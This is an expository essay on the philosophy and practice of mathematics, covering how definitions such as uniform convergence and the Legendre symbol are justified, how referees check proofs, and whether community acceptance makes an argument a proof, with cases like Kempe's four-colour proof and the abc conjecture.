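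Uniform convergence supplies the condition the proof lacks. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is an N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all x. A student who meets this definition without the proof cannot see why N must not depend on x.

Historians have objected to Lakatos's account of this story. He wrote that Philipp Seidel found the definition of uniform convergence in 1847 by looking for the hidden assumption in Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof of the false theorem. But Karl Weierstrass was already using uniform convergence in 1841, apparently without trying to repair a refuted theorem. Some historians also argue that Cauchy's theorem was true as he meant it, because he also required convergence at points infinitely close to a given one.

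These objections concern how people came to the definition. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, distinguishes how a definition is found from the reason for adopting it, and points out that a computer could produce a good definition at random. The proof needs uniform convergence, regardless of who found it first or why. The history is still evidence against any claim that mathematicians generally arrive at definitions by repairing failed proofs.

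### Definitions that turn out to be natural

Some definitions matter for theorems that nobody had in mind when introducing them. Tappenden's main example is the Legendre symbol, which concerns the remainders of square numbers. Given two different odd primes, we can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as the first prime on division by the second, and then ask the same question with the primes exchanged. For 3 and 7, the first answer is no, because squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7. The second is yes, because 7 and the square 4 both leave remainder 1 on division by 3. For 5 and 7 both answers are no, and for 5 and 11 both are yes. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, the two answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case they differ.

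The Legendre symbol (n/p) is 0 if n is a multiple of p. Otherwise it is 1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n on division by p, and −1 if none does. With this symbol, the law becomes a single formula:

(p/q)(q/p) = (−1)^((p − 1)(q − 1)/4).

For 3 and 7 the exponent is 3, so the product is −1 and the answers differ. The symbol also shortens proofs. Carl Friedrich Gauss's first proof of the law had eight cases, and Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slight generalization of the symbol to reduce them to two.

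Tappenden argues that whether the Legendre symbol is artificial is itself a mathematical question, and that later research has answered it. The question arises because the symbol seems only to move the cases from the theorem into the definition. In his example, inventing a word for "milkshake or Saturn" would not produce a unified theory of milkshakes and Saturn. The Legendre symbol, however, is multiplicative, meaning that (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p). For instance, (3/7) and (5/7) are both −1, and (15/7) is 1. Nearly two hundred years after work on quadratic reciprocity began, mathematicians reached a far more general reciprocity law, whose central function reduces to the Legendre symbol in the case of ordinary squares.

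Nobody could have learned this from the wording of the definition. If Tappenden is right, neither a student nor the person who invented a definition can always tell whether it is good by inspecting it.

Mathematicians also replace definitions of familiar words. At school, a prime is a number other than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Among the positive whole numbers, the primes are also exactly the numbers other than 1 that divide a product only if they divide one of its factors. (Weber's readers had to supply half of this equivalence when they judged the student's argument about n·n = 3x.) The two properties are not equivalent in some larger number systems. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole numbers, 2 still can't be factored without using 1 or −1 as a factor. But 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and 2 divides 6 without dividing either factor.

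Algebraic number theorists had to decide which property should define "prime". They chose the property that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors, because the most important facts about primes depend on it. They call a number "irreducible" if it has the property taught in school, that its only divisors are trivial ones such as 1 and itself. Tappenden thinks it matters little whether we describe this as a change of meaning or as a discovery about primes, so long as we recognize it as an advance in knowledge.

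He allows that the choice depends on context. One of Coumans and Consoli's interviewees chose differently, preferring constructive definitions, which one can check by a finite procedure. One can list all the divisors of a number and see whether there are exactly two, but can't run through the infinitely many products that the number might divide.

### Reasons that Lakatos left out

Werndl tested Lakatos's account on ergodic theory, a twentieth-century field that studies the long-run behavior of systems that change by a fixed rule. She looked at how articles and books justify the field's main definitions of randomness, and found that only one definition, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, was proof-generated.

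Entropy roughly measures how much new information a system can produce per step. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss, and a fair three-sided die about 1.58 bits per throw. Mathematicians wanted to know whether such systems might differ only in notation, and an earlier method of comparison could not tell these two apart. Entropy can distinguish them, because systems that differ only in notation have equal entropy. That makes the definition proof-generated, but it also expresses an idea about randomness that people valued before there was a proof to repair.

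The second reason, which Werndl calls natural-world justification, is that the definition makes precise an informal idea that helps to describe or understand the world. No proof can guarantee that the definition matches the idea, and the same is true of formal definitions in arguments about AI alignment. There may also be several good ways to make the same vague idea precise.

Werndl calls a definition condition-justified if it is equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already cared about. She gives the example of the radius of convergence of a power series a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, which is the number R such that the series converges when |x| < R and diverges when |x| > R. Many books instead define R by an equivalent formula, 1 divided by the upper limit of the kth root of |aₖ|. A beginner may find this formula arbitrary but can use it to calculate R. For 1 + 2x + 4x²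 + 8x³ + …, the kth root of 2ᵏ is 2, so R is 1/2.

Werndl calls a definition redundancy-justified if it drops a condition that follows from the others. Measure theory, which generalizes length and area, uses collections of sets that contain the complement of every member and the union of every sequence of members. Some definitions also require intersections, which is redundant because the points in both A and B are exactly those in neither complement. The shorter definition leaves less to check, but a beginner may find the longer one easier to understand, so she thinks either may be better, depending on the purpose.

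A reader who mistakes one kind of justification for another can misexplain a definition. Werndl discusses a definition from 1970 that describes the systems equivalent to endless throws of a die, without mentioning infinite sequences. Philosophers tried to explain it as capturing an intuitive idea of randomness, but their explanations didn't fit it, and one covered only half of the definition. Werndl thinks they overlooked that the definition is justified by its equivalence to an earlier one.

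Authors rarely help readers avoid this. In Werndl's case study, they mostly hinted at the reasons for a definition, and standard textbooks often gave none. The reasons are therefore largely tacit, but people could probably write them down, as Werndl did for one field. Her claim that all four kinds of reason are widespread is based on her general knowledge of mathematics, but one field is enough to show that Lakatos's kind is not the only reasonable one.

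### What mathematicians say about their own definitions

Coumans and Consoli interviewed thirteen research mathematicians, nearly all at Dutch universities, in fields from logic to mathematical statistics. Each interview lasted about one to two hours. The interviewer asked each mathematician about the last definition they had made and for examples of good and bad ones. Coumans and Consoli then sorted the answers by theme. Eleven of the thirteen said they create definitions themselves.

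Several described an orderly process in which they work out which concept the problem needs, put it into precise words, and adjust the words to the audience. Few mentioned anything like Lakatos's back-and-forth between proofs and counterexamples, but one said she tries a definition, proves things about it, finds the result inelegant and changes the definition a little.

This is weak evidence against Lakatos. Coumans and Consoli warn that people rationalize when they describe their own work, and observing them might give a different picture. Mathematicians also report skimming proofs, but eye-tracking found no sign of it. People who write definitions for proof-checking software do describe a back-and-forth. According to *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, they often settle on a definition after long trial and error, testing candidates by formalizing standard theorems. This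 may be partly because software is less flexible than people. Baanen, in a talk on the proof checker Lean, notes that mathematicians can switch between several descriptions of the real numbers, whereas a formal library has to be built on one.

Whether the interviewees considered a definition good depended heavily on its purpose. One said that abstract definitions make for short, elegant proofs but are bad for intuition, and that concrete ones are better for building it. Another recalled a concept with two equivalent definitions, one about half a page long and the other a few lines. The short one uses technical terms, and explaining them would take up much of the space saved, so it is short only for readers who already know them. Mathematicians likewise judge how much detail a proof needs by what its readers can fill in themselves.

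Other considerations had little to do with logic. After a referee's comments, one interviewee gave a number that appeared in a lemma its own definition, to make the paper's story clearer. Another objected to articles that open with 28 definitions, because the reader can't tell which ones matter. A third spent an afternoon in the library looking through dictionaries for a name for a concept, and thinks the name is part of the reason the concept caught on. With only thirteen interviewees, the study can't show how common any of these views is, and Coumans and Consoli don't claim that it does.

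### How a student could learn this

A doctoral student mostly reads finished definitions, with the failed versions removed. Supervisors can show her those earlier versions. One of Coumans and Consoli's interviewees interrupted a doctoral student who was talking about the "solutions" of a system of equations and asked for the precise conditions, because without them the two were not talking about the same thing. Another interviewee made precise a concept that her supervisor had thought of, and the concept is named after her.

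When a student's proof fails on some odd case, she has to decide whether to repair the proof, restrict the theorem or change the definition, as Lakatos's class does. She can also work backwards from a published definition by deleting a condition and looking for the line of the proof that fails. If she lets N depend on x in the definition of uniform convergence, the proof above fails where it needs one n for all nearby points.

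Boundary cases serve a similar purpose. In *Expert Mathematicians' Approach to Understanding Definitions*, Parameswaran (2010) concluded that examples play the largest part in how research mathematicians come to understand a definition, and that equivalent versions and resolved conflicts also help. In a pilot study reported in *How Do Mathematicians Make Sense of Definitions?*, Kinzel, Cavey and colleagues noticed that mathematicians emphasized examples differently when describing their approach than when working on a definition.

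The number 1 is a boundary case for "prime". If it counted as prime, 6 would have the prime factorizations 2·3, 1·2·3, 1·1·2·3 and so on. Many people believe that mathematicians exclude 1 to avoid this, but an algebraic number theorist told Tappenden that this reason is not especially compelling. In general number systems, the numbers that divide 1 play a different role from the primes, so 1 belongs in another category. Both explanations lead to the same definition, but only the second lets a student work out that −1 belongs in the same category as 1, because it also divides 1.

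Specialists can thus share a judgment of a definition but have different reasons for it, and a student learns something from hearing those reasons. Two of Coumans and Consoli's interviewees disliked defining compactness, a property of spaces, in terms of sequences. One objected that an ordinary interval fails to be compact under this definition if one accepts only constructive reasoning. The other objected that the definition refers to the natural numbers, which have nothing to do with the space.

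Sometimes even experts can't explain why a definition needs a particular condition. mathbabe's *the art of definition* (2013) describes a graduate seminar on triangulated categories, whose definition includes a mysterious condition called the octahedral axiom. By this account, mathematicians agree that they need this axiom or something very like it, but still struggle to say why. A student in such a seminar encounters a tacit standard directly, by seeing experts confident in a judgment they can't yet justify.

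Before the doctorate, teaching is mostly about understanding definitions that somebody else has chosen. Rupnow and Fukawa-Connelly (2024), in *How mathematicians characterize and attempt to develop understanding of concepts and definitions*, interviewed thirteen mathematicians at four American universities who had recently taught courses involving proofs. All of them wanted students to be able to state a definition. Eight made remarks favoring knowing it word for word, ten wanted students to be able to reconstruct a correct version, and five were in both groups. Eight expected students to give examples or counterexamples. One said that a student whose only example of a commutative ring is the integers has probably missed the point.

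To build this understanding, ten of the thirteen mathematicians recommended homework, eight told students to expect to struggle, and five recommended going back over notes and definitions. When the interviewers asked why these activities help, the mathematicians mostly answered that they had learned that way themselves, or that mathematics courses had always worked like this. The advice may be good, but the study didn't test whether it works. Rupnow and Fukawa-Connelly also cite earlier research showing that teachers stress the clarity of definitions and typically say little about the freedom mathematicians have in making them. A student taught like this may begin a doctorate without having had to choose between two correct definitions.

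None of these studies follows doctoral students as they learn to make that choice. In *Researching how professional mathematicians construct new mathematical definitions*, Martín-Molina, González-Regaña and Gavilán-Izquierdo (2018) studied established researchers instead, arguing that we must understand how mathematicians do research before thinking about how to educate future mathematicians.

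## What referees check

When a student submits a paper to a journal, a referee who doesn't know the student has to decide whether its proofs are correct. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments on validity, the referee has weeks or months, usually works in the paper's field, and can send the author questions.

By far the largest study of this work is Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024). He interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 120 short opinions on the importance of papers, 100 technical reports and 50 emails. This evidence comes mostly from the upper end of the profession. Greiffenhagen acknowledges in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2024) that 70 of the 111 journals the editors discussed were in the top quarter of a ranking, because editors of good journals were more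 willing to reply.

### Importance comes first

At a leading journal, someone must decide that the result matters before anyone checks the proofs. The editor first rejects papers that are clearly unsuitable. Some editors reject most submissions at this stage, and others hardly any. For the rest, the editor asks one or more senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on whether the paper would be worth publishing if all its proofs were correct. One editor expects this to take one to five minutes. The mathematicians often read only the introduction, and they may already know the result from a talk or a preprint.

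If the opinions are favorable, the editor looks for a technical referee to check the proofs. At some journals, a paper that gets this far has an 80 to 90 percent chance of acceptance. At others the chance is still below half, because the technical referee judges the paper's importance again.

Leading journals began to judge a paper's interest separately from its correctness in the early 2000s, when submissions were growing fast and experts were agreeing to write fewer full reports. According to one editor, most rejected papers fail because they aren't interesting enough, so asking about interest first saves a lot of work. But an author rejected at this stage learns almost nothing about her proofs, because often the only reason the editor can pass on is that the experts didn't find the result important enough.

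The technical referee is often a younger mathematician, whom the editor may know of only because one of the senior experts suggested the name. Editors think younger people have more time and gain more from working through a paper. One editor told Greiffenhagen that older mathematicians who can see how to prove a lemma tend to skip the paper's own proof. A referee who does this has checked that the lemma is true without checking the author's proof.

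Most journals ask for only one technical report, since a second would duplicate too much work. The interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, compared with the two to six hours reported in other disciplines. Fifty hours was not unusual for one of them, and another remembered spending about six weeks solely on refereeing one paper. Editors regard correctness as nearly objective, so some will accept a technical referee whom the author has suggested, or even a colleague from the same corridor, though they would not ask that colleague whether the paper was important.

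### Where a referee looks

Many interviewees said they look for the structure of the argument rather than reading the paper line by line. They separate the steps they could carry out themselves with known techniques from those they have no idea how to do, and spend their time on the second group. Referees have often worked on the same problem, so they know where earlier attempts got stuck. One said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because he knows the difficulty has to be there.

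The proof about limits of continuous functions shows this on a small scale. An analyst who remembers the example xⁿ will skip the middle of the proof's three terms and check the outer two, where xⁿ causes trouble. If the author has handled those properly, the rest is almost certainly fine.

Referees also slow down when something looks wrong but they can't yet say what. A lemma may not fit with what they know from other papers, or a result may seem too strong for the methods used. The logic student's supervisor had the second kind of doubt. One interviewee said that a referee who can't point to a mistake at first can usually find the problem eventually by looking harder at the suspicious place.

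The writing can also make a referee suspicious. One interviewee wants to check every word when a careful paper suddenly becomes casual and its level of detail changes. The author may have found that part easy, or may have been unable to write it out. A student can avoid some of this suspicion by keeping the level of detail even.

This way of reading is efficient, but the author and the referee may both miss a mistake in a step that looks routine. One interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper whose first part was excellent, and admitted he or she had simply believed the second part because it was plausible.

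These are all mathematicians' descriptions of their own reading, and such descriptions can be unreliable. In a 2014 survey, 92 percent of respondents agreed that they often skim a proof before reading it line by line, but Inglis and Alcock found no skimming when they tracked mathematicians' eyes. However, the ten people they tracked were reading as if to write a short summary, and the papers were new to them. A referee who has spent years on a problem may well start in the middle of the paper.

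### How much checking editors expect

For *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and received 13 replies. Of the eleven editors who answered the question about checking, six thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail, and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that in practice he was happy to find a referee who checked some. The editors expected 5 to 80 hours of checking, though many declined to give a number because it depends so much on the paper. On average, they thought 52.3 percent of referees did a good job of checking correctness.

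Thirteen editors are too few to show what editors in general expect, but referees also disagree about this. The 92 percent figure comes from Mejía-Ramos and Weber's survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, which followed up their earlier interviews. Both studies are called *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. According to Greiffenhagen, 54 of the respondents described how they referee, and they differed over whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors. Presumably most of the others had never refereed. Dreher and Heinze (2018) regard this survey and similar studies as mostly exploratory, and call for better instruments and larger samples.

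A philosopher interviewed Danish mathematicians (seven according to one publication, eight according to another) and found that, as referees, they typically did not check every detail. They compared the results with what they already knew and worked through the parts that surprised them. The philosopher argues that a single referee with these habits is enough to assess whether a proof is valid.

A single report may be enough for a journal to publish a paper. But according to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians won't use a result whose proof they haven't checked until several experts have vouched for it.

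None of these studies found that referees routinely verify every line. In *How to referee a math paper*, Rowland (2024) explains why he can't. He has refereed more than 90 papers and usually felt afterward that he had done a bad job. The authors had worked on their theorems for months, and he could spare a few days or, more realistically, hours. Unless he had already worked with all the ideas in a paper, he couldn't expect to understand the argument better than its authors did. So he filled his reports with other remarks, for instance that the title was misleading. The American Mathematical Society sets a more achievable standard in its guidelines, which require the referee to be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate.

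Agreement between referees can't be measured when each paper has only one, so Geist and colleagues studied conferences, which use several. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a mathematics conference scored 0.78. Seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems, scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13.

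That result may not mean that referees can judge proofs more objectively than experiments, because these referees were recommending acceptance or rejection, which depends on importance as well as correctness. The sample also included only one purely mathematical conference. Löwe later concluded that data on referees' agreement can't show whether mathematics is an exception among the sciences.

### Why the usual complaint is a gap

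Referees' usual serious complaint is that the proof has a gap. Some can follow the argument but object that the author has left them too much work, while others have tried to fill in a step and got stuck. Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result, though almost every technical report lists small errors, sometimes several pages of them.

A referee who gets stuck often can't tell from the text whether the gap is harmless. Some referees write openly that they don't know whether a gap they found matters. One of them returned to a proof in the second round and could no longer see why he had objected to it. A referee can report a gap as soon as he gets stuck, but to report an error he has to find a false step or a counterexample. Errors that survive until submission also tend to be where the author thought the argument too obvious to examine, and the text there is likely to be brief.

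The best-known case concerns Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and Nick Katz was one of the referees. Greiffenhagen retells the story from Simon Singh's history of the theorem. Two referees spent a whole summer on the proof and emailed Wiles questions every day. Wiles could answer most of them easily, so those steps were not real gaps. Then they asked about a step he couldn't justify, and it turned out to be a fundamental flaw. He needed about a year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to get around it.

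Katz had already heard Wiles present the proof in a lecture course and had not noticed the problem. Thurston may be right that specialists learn a proof much faster from one another than from a paper, but Katz found this flaw only when he had to understand the written argument well enough to ask about each part he couldn't follow. The question that exposed it seemed no different from his harmless ones until Wiles tried to answer it.

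Authors usually fill the gaps that referees find in their proofs. This can take several rounds, because a repair in one place may create a problem in another. Referees lose patience, and one warned the editor that he would not read the paper again if the next version was as careless.

Sometimes the author has explained a step as fully as he can and remains convinced of it, while the referee still doesn't believe it but can't find a mistake. One interviewee had reached this point after working through a paper with a colleague for several weeks, and the case was still open at the time of the interview. Another editor had asked several people for quick opinions on a paper and was puzzled when nobody replied. He eventually learned at a party that the specialists doubted the result, but nobody had found an error yet.

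An editor can end the process without knowing who is right. One editor told a referee that if he still couldn't tell whether the result was true after three unsuccessful attempts, the journal would move on. Geist and colleagues describe rejection as the default at mathematics journals, because the referee has to give reasons for accepting a paper. A stalemate therefore counts against the author, as it did against the logic student in his supervision meeting.

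### Who answers for a mistake

Everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author primarily responsible for correctness, because nobody else knows the paper nearly as well. One assigned 100 percent of the responsibility to the author and a further 85 percent to the referee, knowing that the total exceeded 100. But one interviewee had heard junior colleagues say they would wait for a journal to accept their theorem before using it in further work. He thought that an author who won't vouch for a result can't expect anyone else to.

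This division of responsibility also gives referees a reason to check some authors' papers less carefully. Refereeing in mathematics is usually single-blind, so the referee knows who wrote the paper but the author doesn't learn who refereed it. If a mathematician has published many papers that held up, a referee may decide not to spend weeks on the details of the next one. An editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking when the author is well known, since submitting a correct paper is the author's concern. The same editor insists on checking everything when good results come from someone less known.

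Referees check new PhDs most closely because these authors have no record that would justify trusting them. With an unknown author, the referee may first ask whether methods like these could prove such a theorem at all. One editor told Greiffenhagen that the system would break down if referees were this strict with everyone. The policy makes sense if careful authors stay careful, but it means that two people can submit proofs with the same gap and get different treatment. About all a new author can do is write out more than a famous one would need to.

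Referees trust an author mainly in the areas where he has worked before, and look harder when he moves into a new one. They also remember who writes sloppy papers, and may warn the editor. In the 2009 experiments, a famous name raised the ratings of a heuristic and a picture but not of complete proofs, so it probably matters most where a referee hasn't filled in the details. Relying on reputation is riskiest when a very good mathematician writes a difficult technical paper and everybody believes the result. One editor called such papers the hard case, because the theorem may be true while the proof has a deep and subtle fault.

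Hiding authors' names from referees would remove this kind of trust. In 2022 the American Mathematical Society began hiding names at two of its journals to reduce bias. Many of the interviewees thought the practice impractical because most papers are already online under their authors' names.

Editors disagreed about whether a journal's rank affects how carefully its papers are refereed. Several believed that weaker journals hardly referee at all, but one suspected the opposite, because those journals ask people who get fewer requests and have more time. Most of the interviewees edited strong journals, so they may not know how weaker ones referee.

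### What authors learn, and which errors remain

A new author can learn more from a technical report than from a mark on an exercise, because the referee says where he got stuck. The referee may ask for more detail in one proof and less in another. One referee recommended shortening a paper because its methods had already appeared in full elsewhere. The author learns from such comments what one specialist regards as common knowledge. Adam could otherwise learn this only from his supervisor's revisions.

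An author can't infer much from the passages a referee doesn't mention. The referee may have checked them or just found them plausible. Some referees certify that everything is correct, while others write only that they found no mistakes or that they are comfortable with the overall structure. Editors can't always tell how much work went into a report either. One editor said that if he has held a paper for months and the report is unsatisfactory, he usually publishes the paper anyway, though grudgingly.

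Mistakes therefore get into print. In 1935 the mathematician Maurice Lecat published a collection of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. People usually find an error when they try to use a result or prove it another way, and one interviewee thought that authors find most of them. Another found a serious mistake in his own paper while reading the printer's proofs. The referee had missed it, and he had to withdraw the paper. The theorem was true, and somebody else proved it two years later.

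Errors in important papers tend to come out quickly because many people use those papers, whereas an error in a paper that nobody reads may stay there for good. Some mathematicians conclude that journals could stop refereeing, since readers will test whatever matters. Most of the editors disagreed. They trusted published papers more than preprints, and some refuse to publish a paper that depends on an unpublished one.

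This arrangement works less well for very long proofs. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces was 1,728 pages long in preprint. The mathematician Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year, and wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it.

Senior mathematicians told Greiffenhagen that they sometimes have to remind graduate students that published results can be wrong. One had a doctoral student who was about to finish. When the student explained his main result at the blackboard, the supervisor saw that it could not be true. The student said he had checked all his computations, and he had, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

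## Whether acceptance by mathematicians makes an argument a proof

A referee had presumably accepted the published paper that misled the doctoral student, but it contained a mistake. Most mathematicians would say its argument had never been a proof. Some well-known writers on mathematics, however, seem to hold that an argument is a proof if mathematicians accept it as one. If they are right, the paper contained a proof until somebody noticed the mistake.

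### Three claims about acceptance

People who call proof a social matter may mean that acceptance alone makes an argument a proof. They may mean only that acceptance is good evidence that an argument is a proof. Or they may mean that mathematicians start to build on a theorem once their colleagues accept it, which nobody disputes. Thurston learned at Berkeley to quote whatever his field accepted, but he also learned that some of it was false.

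In a 1977 logic textbook, the mathematician Yuri Manin came close to claiming that acceptance alone makes an argument a proof. He wrote that a proof becomes a proof only after the social act of accepting it as one. But he added that the ideal proof, unchanged since Euclid, reaches its conclusion from obvious assumptions by obviously valid steps. This ideal gives people a reason to accept one argument and refuse another, so even for Manin acceptance can't be all that matters. Hersh wrote in 1993 that in practice a proof is an argument that convinces qualified judges, but it is hard to explain who is qualified without mentioning the ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

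The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave the best-known account of acceptance as evidence in 1979. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem after colleagues have discussed, taught and simplified its proof and used the theorem elsewhere, not merely because somebody has written out a proof. Errors tend to come to light in this process. They were arguing against a plan to prove computer programs correct. They expected such proofs to be too long and dull for anyone to read, so the proofs would never go through the same process.

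*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a machine's proof becomes mathematics only after people have criticized it, removed the bloat and fitted it into what they understand. It also cites Socrates, who wanted others to agree with him only if he seemed to be speaking the truth.

Socrates's condition is a problem for the view that acceptance makes an argument a proof. A referee reads a paper to find out whether its arguments are proofs. If acceptance by the profession made them proofs, she would have nothing to find out and no reason to vote for or against them.

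A more careful defender could say that the community sets the standard, for instance by deciding which steps need no argument. That is plausible, and it explains why the standard varies between fields. But a community can misapply a standard it has set. People invented the rules of chess, yet an illegal move is still illegal when both players and the arbiter overlook it.

Defenders of the standard view of rigor can agree with all of this. Hamami treats acceptance as evidence that an argument has a formal counterpart, and Burgess, in discussing retraction, assumes that an accepted argument may never have been rigorous.

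### Proofs that experts can check, and proofs they could fix

D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* compares two recent accounts of what mathematicians require before they accept a proof. Easwaran, in the same work as his rule about gaps, argues that a proof must be transferable. That is, a typical expert must be able to become convinced of the theorem using only the text of the proof and what she already knows.

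Easwaran used this condition to explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs, even very reliable ones. For example, a quick way to test whether a large odd number n is prime is to pick a number below n at random and do a short calculation with it. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible choices. The chance that a number that isn't prime passes fifty times is less than 1 in 10³⁰, which makes fifty rounds of the test more reliable than any referee.

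The author can print the fifty numbers, but the reader can't tell from the page whether he drew them at random or chose them to hide a factor, so she has to take his word for it. So mathematicians are asking for something besides a high probability that the result is right.

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell gave the other answer in a study of the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all other finite groups are built. The proof that the classification is complete is too long for any one person to check. It contains known errors and probably some unknown ones, but group theorists call the classification a theorem. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that a proof with errors can be acceptable if it is fixable, meaning that experts could correct it without significant new mathematics.

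D'Alessandro points out that these answers conflict. He calls a proof broken if it has an error that makes the argument incorrect as written and that a typical expert couldn't repair at once. A reader of a broken proof has to notice the error and search for a repair, which might not exist, so the text and her prior knowledge aren't enough to convince her. If some acceptable proofs are broken, then not all acceptable proofs are transferable.

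Mathematicians have accepted broken proofs, so denying this doesn't resolve the difficulty. Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture, for example, were closer to a sketch than a full proof. Mathematicians who worked through them found incorrect statements and gaps, but no problem that Perelman's own methods couldn't solve, and they gave him credit for the theorem.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell suggest another solution, which is to ask whether a proof could convince a community whose members each check a part. D'Alessandro agrees that sharing the work helps when a proof is too long for one person to check, but denies that it helps when the proof contains an error, since the error remains however many people read it.

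D'Alessandro's own solution weakens Easwaran's condition. A competent reader must still be able to check every step, which rules out the random numbers. But the proof may contain errors as long as it is what he calls corrigible, meaning that it is correct in outline and experts can fix it wherever it is broken. The outline must be correct because some fixable arguments are not proofs. D'Alessandro imagines a badly prepared student who half remembers the proof of a calculus theorem and writes down a muddle in an exam. Any teacher could repair it without new mathematics, but nobody would accept it as a proof.

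He also thinks this tolerance serves mathematics well. In 2020 the median paper at several leading journals already waited more than a year and a half for acceptance. If referees had to find every error, the wait would be much longer, and most of the extra errors they caught would be harmless. That seems right for the profession as a whole, but the tolerance doesn't help someone who relies on a paper with a harmful error.

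D'Alessandro describes what mathematicians accept. He uses "proof" for any serious attempt at one, so he isn't claiming that an argument with a fatal error proves its theorem. His condition for acceptance depends on a prediction that others could fix any problems in the argument, and such predictions can be wrong.

### Kempe and the four colors

Mathematicians made a mistaken forecast of this kind in 1879, when they accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that countries sharing a border have different colors. In 1890, Percy Heawood found that the proof was wrong.

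Euler's formula implies that every map has a country with at most five neighbors. Kempe left such a country blank, assumed that the rest of the map was already colored, and tried to free a color for the blank country. If its neighbors use three colors or fewer, one of the four colors is already free.

Suppose the blank country has four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. Consider the chain of all countries that can be reached from the red neighbor by crossing only red and green countries. If this chain does not include the green neighbor, swapping red and green throughout it turns the red neighbor green and frees red for the blank country. If the chain does include the green neighbor, it forms a ring with the blank country that separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. The chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the blue neighbor then can't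 reach the yellow neighbor, so swapping its colors frees blue.

This part of the proof is correct. With five neighbors, the hard case is red, blue, red, green, yellow, where two chains start from the blue neighbor. One runs through blue and green countries to the green neighbor, and the other through blue and yellow countries to the yellow neighbor. (If either chain is missing, a single swap frees blue.) Kempe then made two swaps:

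1. The blue-green chain cuts off the second red neighbor from the yellow one. Swap red and yellow from that red neighbor outward, which turns it yellow.
2. The blue-yellow chain cuts off the first red neighbor from the green one. Swap red and green from that red neighbor outward, which turns it green.

No neighbor is red any more, so red is free. Each swap is legitimate by itself, but the first may break the blue-yellow chain that the second depends on by turning some of its yellow countries red. The second swap can then spread to the green neighbor and turn it red. Heawood drew a map of 25 countries on which the method fails. He also showed that Kempe's idea does prove that five colors are enough.

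Mathematicians accepted Kempe's argument for eleven years, until Heawood found a gap in it. They say it was never a proof, so they don't treat acceptance as what makes an argument a proof. A change of standards can't explain their verdict, as it might with Euclid's diagrams, because Kempe's first readers would have had to agree with Heawood's objection if anyone had raised it. In Fallis's terms, the argument had an inferential gap from the start.

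Acceptance in 1879 was evidence that the argument was correct, but weaker evidence than it looked, because the step that fails resembles one the reader has just checked. Referees still tend to pass over steps that look routine.

An expert in 1880 might well have judged Kempe's proof corrigible too, though nobody could have fixed it with the mathematics of the time. Its outline was sound, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken still used Kempe's chains when they proved the theorem in 1976. But they also needed a computer to work through 1,834 cases, by the count in *Proofs as Rhetoric*, an essay on proof as persuasion.

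Later mathematicians cut the number of cases to 633 and had a computer check the whole argument formally. *Proofs as Rhetoric* reports that some accomplished mathematicians still regard the problem as open. They find it unsatisfying that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and they wonder how anyone can trust a machine whose work nobody can follow. So mathematicians may also not accept an argument that is very probably correct.

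### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians disagree about whether to accept a proof of the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers with no common factor. If r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, then c is usually smaller than r. In 3 + 125 = 128, however, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30 and c is much larger. The conjecture is that such cases are rare, in the sense that for every ε > 0, only finitely many sums have c > r^(1 + ε).

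In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki released a series of long preprints that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. *Proofs as Rhetoric* recounts that mathematicians found the writing and notation too difficult to tell whether the papers contained errors. In 2018 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, and Jakob Stix reported what they considered a gap at a central step. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. In 2021 a journal of his institute in Kyoto published the papers. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling them.

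Publication did not end the dispute. *ABC implies that Ramanujan's tau function misses almost all primes* (March 2026) still treats abc as an unproved assumption. One paper doesn't show what the whole field thinks, but a theorem is stronger without an assumption, so its authors had good reason to drop this one if they thought they could.

Anyone who thinks that acceptance makes an argument a proof has to say whose acceptance counts here. If the journal's referees are enough, abc is a theorem even though leading specialists reject its proof. If the specialists' judgment matters more, the natural explanation is that they are better at recognizing a proof. But that requires that an argument can be a proof or not before anyone judges it.

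Easwaran's condition explains the general reluctance better. Experts have read the papers carefully without being convinced, so the argument does not seem transferable. Mochizuki's supporters can reply that his theory takes years to learn, and that someone who hasn't learned it isn't a typical expert in it. This reply has some force, since every specialized proof is unreadable to outsiders. But Scholze and Stix named a particular step, and the explanations they received did not satisfy them. When the logic student and his supervisor reached a similar point, the supervisor told the student to write the step out in detail.

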